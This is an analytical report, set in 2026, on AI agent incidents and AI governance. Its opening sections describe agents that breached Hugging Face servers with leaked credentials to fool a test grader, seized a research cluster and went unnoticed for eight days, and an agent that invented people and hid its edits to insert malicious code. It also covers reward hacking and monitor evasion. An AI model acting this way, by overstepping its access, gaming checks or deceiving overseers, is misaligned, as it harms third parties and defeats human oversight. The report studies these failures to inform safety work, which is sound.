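OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way, and the test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

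The sequence of events comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- 12 May: During training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Others found it and began leaving notes too. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month.
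- Early July: The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, but the people in charge of the response didn't understand what the messages meant.
- 8 July: An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board by asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- 9 July: A newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others.
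- 10 July: An agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them.
- 11 July: Agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to help.
- 12 July: Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off the rest.
- 19 July: A security alert led OpenAI to agents that were now attacking its own systems and had taken control of a research cluster. The next day it connected them to the breach.

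About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym. Judging by what they wrote, which is the main evidence investigators had, they believed that an automatic grader would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

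METR looked at the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 cited helping other agents. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which METR considers less important because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

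On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, but they misunderstood it. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flag they had calculated.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a proposal to send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, although agents on the same board were using other people's credentials. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

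Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' reasoning supports his claim, but harmless intentions would give little protection if an agent ever had to do something more destructive to pass a test.

METR's findings about motives are less certain than its counts. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of these, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it, and it didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely.

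### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

At the end of July, AISI found that agents in one of its own hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, all with open internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. These runs were not independent, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

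In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

This is stronger evidence of deception aimed at people than anything METR found. OpenAI's agents had put great effort into fooling an automatic grader. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked actions, all of which were small trials. The agents had also given malicious files innocent descriptions, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by humans.

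AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The exercise was hard, a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI has not established when the agents understood that their actions were real.

Anthropic had by then also found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, compared with one affected run in 12 at AISI. The comparison is misleading if most of Anthropic's agents had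 no way to reach a real system.

*Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Because the exercise was supposed to be closed, an agent had some reason to assume that any computer it reached was part of it. Anthropic's cases are therefore weaker evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents wrote that the target was a third party.

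### A habit or a lasting aim?

OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. The agent received a high score, so training reinforced the cheating.

OpenAI found that such cheating, attempts to probe off-limits systems, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common during training that contributed to the research model. The model therefore learned a tendency from one set of tasks and applied it to another. That is more than a single mistake, but a tendency to get tasks marked as passed is much narrower than the long-term aims in MIRI's argument.

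The habit also depended heavily on circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary customers get. This suggests that the aim behind the attacks is probably not strong, unless the model is hiding it. But if half of all agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 200, or 100 agents in a group of 20,000.

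Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, as one might expect if they had a wider aim. One agent ended its run early, with a very large budget left, after others persuaded it to do so for an experiment on the grader. It sacrificed less than it appears, because it thought it had already ruined its own chances by seeing the calculated flag. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents work together on a shared task.

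The evidence gives mixed support to Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR examined, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared systems, which are useful for many goals. But the agents that agreed to end their own runs did not treat self-preservation as an end in itself.

OpenAI could test these explanations by repeating the impossible tasks and telling the agents, truthfully, that the calculated flag would pass. If the agents submitted it and stopped, they were probably pursuing only the score. If they went on collecting credentials, that would be much better evidence of a wider aim. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. METR told AI developers, in recommendations reported by The Decoder, that a full investigation of such questions could take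 weeks or months.

### Why good test results are harder to trust

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which runs made it suspicious, so suspicion may not be what made it behave better. Still, the gap is large enough to make a good test result doubtful.

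Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves half the time when it thinks the situation is real. Its developer would see misbehaviour in 5% of tests, while customers would see it in 50% of comparable situations.

The Hugging Face incident complicates this worry, because those agents knew they were in a test and misbehaved to pass it. Recognising a test doesn't make a model cautious if it expects a reward only for the right answer. It might behave well in an obvious safety test but cheat in one that seems to measure skill, so developers need to look for misconduct in both.

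Investigators know as much as they do about July because the agents wrote down their plans. The agents seem to have assumed that the grader would read their actions but not their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, so the models may never have learned to be careful about it.

Models' written reasoning is already becoming less reliable as evidence, since Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide messages inside ordinary text, so it thinks Astra may be able to evade monitoring mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. A long attack on a well-protected company would be hard to plan without writing anything down. Deliberately giving a wrong answer in a test takes far less planning, so reading a model's reasoning may still reveal complicated attacks after it stops revealing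 dishonest test results. OpenAI says it needs ways of checking alignment that do not depend on written reasoning.

### Evidence that alignment is improving

Astra's best result came in the test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, where it never went after forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 56% of cases. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and let its safeguards observe but not intervene, so the safeguards did not cause this result. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not avoided the forbidden targets simply by giving up. In a separate office-work test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

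These are large improvements, but a score of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. After 300 tests without an attempt, for example, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 200 agents in a group of 20,000. The test also resembles an incident that OpenAI had just studied closely, and OpenAI's training had concentrated on respect for security limits. A harder trial would use impossible tasks that have nothing to do with hacking, such as completing a set of accounts with a missing receipt, and record whether the model reports that the receipt is missing or invents one.

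Monitoring has improved too. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

A new incident in September tested the monitoring better. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The quick response is good evidence that the monitoring works, but the incident also means that OpenAI's alignment work since July had not eliminated such behaviour in its models.

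### Engineering fault or early loss of control?

OpenAI's technical report describes the July attack as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Developers can address each of these with ordinary measures. They can remove broken tasks or reward agents for reporting them, train agents to distrust instructions from strangers, and monitor tests as closely as products. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably count the incident as a failure of engineering and supervision. The agents also don't seem to have fought to keep their access to Hugging Face. When the company cut them off, some assumed the service had a fault and decided to wait.

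The conditions were less unusual than the word "outlier" suggests. AISI and Anthropic found related behaviour in the same month using different models and tests. Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work. In May, for example, one of OpenAI's agents had tried to break through its restrictions because a spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't open.

The main argument for calling the July attack an early loss of control is that OpenAI didn't find out what its agents were doing until eight days after they had entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was able to stop them once it knew, but a more capable group could do much more damage in eight days. The agents also didn't restrain one another. More than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Agents built on the same model are likely to share its faults, so a laboratory can't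 rely on one copy to report another.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and CyberScoop reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The two descriptions are compatible. The cause looks like an engineering fault, because training rewarded cheating and OpenAI was not monitoring the tests. For about a week the effect was a limited loss of control, since people can't correct a system when they don't know what it is doing. None of this shows that the agents had aims that would have survived retraining. Without monitoring, the bad behaviour lasted from May to July even though the agents described it in their own reasoning. A model that kept its aims out of its written reasoning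 would be much harder to catch, and better monitoring of that reasoning would not be enough to rule out such a model.

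## Do the commitments hold under competition?

Monitoring that could catch a dishonest model takes time and computing power, so a developer that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple picture of this problem.

### Why waiting alone is hard

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or go ahead without them. Each cell of the table gives the outcome's value to A and then to B, on an arbitrary scale.

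| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. Going ahead is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

A penalty can change this. If a developer that goes ahead loses more than one point through fines or lost customers, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Repetition can also help, because each developer can promise to wait only as long as the other does. Let δ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. A developer that breaks the deal gains one point a round until its rival notices, and loses one point in every round after that. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, keeping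 the deal is worthwhile only if δ^k ≥ ½. With k = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, and with k = 3 it must be at least 0.79. Slow detection makes a deal fragile. A belief that the next round will decide the race has the same effect, because later rounds are then worth little.

The table may be too pessimistic, because a company that fears catastrophe might value going ahead alone at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then wait if it trusted its rival to wait, so a reliable way to check on the rival would matter more than a penalty. Altman and Amodei both talk as if this were their position. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that researchers must leave the "default path". The table also implies that no company will ever wait alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

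### What OpenAI gave up

In late September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

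Altman and Brockman later described the pause as costly. At the recent trend on the Epoch index, a week without any progress would set a leading company back about a quarter of a point. The actual loss was probably smaller, since some development continued. OpenAI was the main source of information about the incident and the pause, and its embedded assessors did not arrive until November. Outsiders could not see which jobs had stopped or what made the company confident enough to restart them.

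The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks better on its own. But it misled users more often than the previous version about what it had and had not done. It sometimes started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools where that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model for further training.

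The cancellation became public, awkwardly, a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. By November it had also rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI seems to have lost a month or two of sales of one product and little of its position at the frontier.

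This is easier to check than the training pause, because anyone can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale in October, but the reasons for holding it back come from OpenAI's own tests. Even if the company described those reasons accurately, it had a commercial motive to hold back a model that gives users false reports of its work. The decision therefore gives little evidence of what a company would do in the harder case, with a model that customers would like but that makes a catastrophe more likely.

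### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic seems to have given up more by holding back Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, whose author is a critic of the company, Amodei wrote in October that the decision had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The same critic points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the run begin.

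Outsiders can partly check the delay against Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The prospectus does not show whether the computers would otherwise have been ready, so outsiders cannot work out from it how much Anthropic gave up by waiting.

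### Broken promises and continued releases

Developers have also broken promises that were easier to keep. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team doing this research never received that computing power. Musk's xAI missed its May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one in August.

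Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of violating commitments that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul. Google denied the accusation. A late document may do no harm in itself, but publishing test results on time is much easier than holding back a model for four months. If a company fails to publish on time under commercial pressure, others have little reason to rely on it to hold back a model.

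The two largest changes to written policy are Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause and OpenAI's release of Astra without a published Critical standard. Each company made its promise when the situation it covered was still remote, and did not keep it as that situation came closer. A developer in the payoff table would do the same, since a promise is no disadvantage until a rival is close enough to benefit from it.

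Laboratories kept releasing models after the calls to slow down. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second essay. OpenAI launched Sol and Luna within two weeks of Altman's endorsement, and Google released four models in the autumn. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and share sales, but admits that this does not prove anyone timed them. If a company has a launch or a financing event in most months, nearly any essay it publishes will appear close to one.

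Amodei had not asked companies to stop selling finished models, so these releases do not contradict his essays. He is mainly concerned with how fast each model helps build the next. But sales pay for the next round of training, and each launch pressures rivals to respond. By early December, competitors had seen little change in Anthropic's releases, the part of its behaviour that affects them most directly.

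### Grades from outside

Several groups score developers' promises and practices. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute has independent experts grade companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba Cloud came last with a D−. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral sponsor, though the experts set the grades.

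SaferAI, a French non-profit, examines only the written frameworks. In December 2025 its researchers scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other industries, and gave scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a rival's framework already includes. But the remaining 48% required commitments that no developer had made, and companies could reasonably dispute whether methods from aviation or nuclear power suit AI.

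In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored the conduct of 16 companies against the eight promises that developers made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%.

All these scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. A laboratory that guards its weights well but describes none of its methods would score badly. Google DeepMind complained that the July 2025 ratings missed some of its safety work. This is a fair reply to a low score, but it also means the company is asking people to trust work they can't see. The scores also predate the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Astra, so they are a poor guide to the companies' behavior in the past year.

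### What the law requires

The main laws and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
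| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue condition | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties for training above 10^25 operations | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
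| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls; an outside auditor; a board committee | None |

Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the revenue conditions spare them the work of compliance. For large companies, the fines matter more. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $500 million to its developer. A $1 million fine would barely change the decision, but the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, enough to make waiting the better choice if regulators were likely to discover the violation.

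Neither state law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, because signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, which does not exempt it from the Act.

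SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. When OpenAI (2026) announced its own document for regulators, it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Companies may have good legal reasons to keep these documents separate, but a company could then abandon its more ambitious rules without breaking the ones California can enforce.

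The companies also try to influence future regulation. In October, Politico reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly argued that states should be free to go further than federal law.

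Tech Trenches takes the leaked draft as the better guide to what Anthropic wants. The company may instead have changed its position after criticism. Two days after the full text appeared, one of its policy staff said the company would revise the language on state law. Either way, legislators would do better to judge the company by the text it supports when a bill comes to a vote.

### Evaluators inside the companies

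The Accord has no penalties, so it can change a company's behaviour only by making that behaviour easier to see. Embedded evaluators are the most serious attempt to do this. In terms of the payoff table, they reduce the number of rounds before a rival notices cheating.

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly but can't reveal what was removed. METR is in the highest of three planned tiers of access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which is checking the chapter on chemical and biological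 weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

METR's arrangement has already produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached, the heavily redacted estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. Security specialist Jacob Krell objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compares them with the resident teams of examiners at large banks. His objection is strongest for routine compliance, because six people can investigate one well-chosen question in depth but can't also read every incident report.

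Anthropic's other early choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself has proposed rules requiring developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose the most lenient. Accenture's role would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

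OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey.
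- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

What Apollo can publish depends heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is a real protection, but an evaluator with a limited set of records will struggle to establish facts independently.

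thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI limits whom the evaluators may interview, as well as keeping them out of Slack. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also described the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman's public promise.

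The published terms support the former employees' main complaint, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their old employer harshly. OpenAI calls these assessments initial and presents them as part of its commitments under the Accord. It has discussed broader work with METR and a longer study by Transluce in early 2027. If those studies include access to incident records and examine compliance with the Preparedness Framework, the first agreements will look like a cautious start. At present, an evaluator could spend four months at OpenAI without learning whether the September pause happened as the company described it.

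### Checking a training run

A limit on several companies or countries would need checks that work without the developer's cooperation. Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A leading AI chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second and perhaps achieves 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling, these might draw around 45 megawatts, enough for inspectors to find the site from its power supply.

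Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with three parts:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, or a short digital fingerprint of them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the record really leads to the saved snapshots.
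3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large number outside the system.

Tracking chips is becoming harder. US export records account for less of China's total as Chinese companies make more of their own chips, so inspectors would also need records from Chinese factories. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run. If training efficiency triples in a year, a developer could match the 32,000-chip run with fewer than 11,000.

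Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify from outside, because much of its computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. An inspector might have to check whether the results later changed the model's weights. Amodei's waiting period exempts safety work, so someone would also have to log every job that used the new model and decide whether it counted as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names nobody to do this for Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

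### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are still far from inspecting each other's data centres. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to the Chinese state media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). At the summit in Washington later that week, they agreed to continue the talks by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

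A US-China channel for AI incidents is useful only if the two governments know when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might meet that threshold. As of mid-November, public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

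The Hugging Face breach shows how such a hotline could fail even if both governments cooperated. If the victim had been a Chinese company, OpenAI could not have warned anyone in the first eight days, because it didn't know that its agents were responsible. China would have seen an attack from American computers and might have thought it was deliberate. For a hotline to be useful, laboratories therefore need fast internal monitoring.

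Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

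Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never take major military actions by itself (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They would have to decide, for instance, whether it counts as a human decision when an officer takes ten minutes to approve a machine's list of 200 targets.

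By early December, the dialogue had produced a promised hotline, an unwritten military understanding and a plan to compare testing methods. None of these restricts the size of the models either country may train. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China trails the United States narrowly enough to believe it can catch up. In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on chips and on Chinese companies' remote access to them. The tighter controls may preserve the American lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work, but they also give China less reason to let American inspectors count its chips.

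## How likely is catastrophe, and how should one act on uncertain odds?

The likelihood of a catastrophe partly determines how much a company should give up for a delay, or a government for an inspection agreement. Carlsmith got his figure by multiplying his probability estimates for six claims. Most other published figures come from asking people directly for a probability.

### What AI researchers say

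AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In 2023 it received 2,778 replies and randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The wordings below follow *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the medians come from the *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys and defends their method there.

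| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 5% |

Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one of the questions, but the mention of control may have made disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit should, if anything, have lowered the answers, but the median didn't change. A difference of a few points between two surveys may therefore come from the wording alone.

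Answers also varied widely around the medians. Some respondents gave very high numbers, which raised the mean answer to the general question to 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance.

AI Impacts published its newest survey results in September 2026 but collected the responses in December 2024, a year and a half before the Hugging Face breach. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

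Concern among researchers probably grew, but by much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers. If many say 5%, many say 10% and few say anything in between, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two points.

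### Who answers, and how they think about the question

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. Of those who did, 51% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If the people who did not reply were half as likely to give such an estimate, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%, and the median estimate would fall below 10%.

Grace offers several reasons to doubt that the bias was that large in 2023, when 15% replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end, so few people quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This last check is the most convincing, because people with no interest in the subject had no obvious reason to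 respond just to raise the alarm. But it can't rule out bias from people ignoring the survey because they find all such questions silly.

Selection can matter far more when people choose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a version of AI Impacts' general question before the event began. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Much of the gap probably comes from who turned up, although the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and asked people to pick a range instead of giving their own number.

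Estimates also depend on the form of the answer. In a 2023 experiment, researchers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. That change would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace replies that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher numbers than the rest. Her reply is a better defense of the median than of the small answers, where respondents may well not distinguish between one in a thousand and one in a million.

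Asking AI models doesn't avoid these problems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question to 241 models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect material in their training data, including the published polls.

### Forecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks about events that can later be checked. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, encouraged specialists and superforecasters to persuade one another. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. FRI's standing panel answered a similar question in 2026.

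| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
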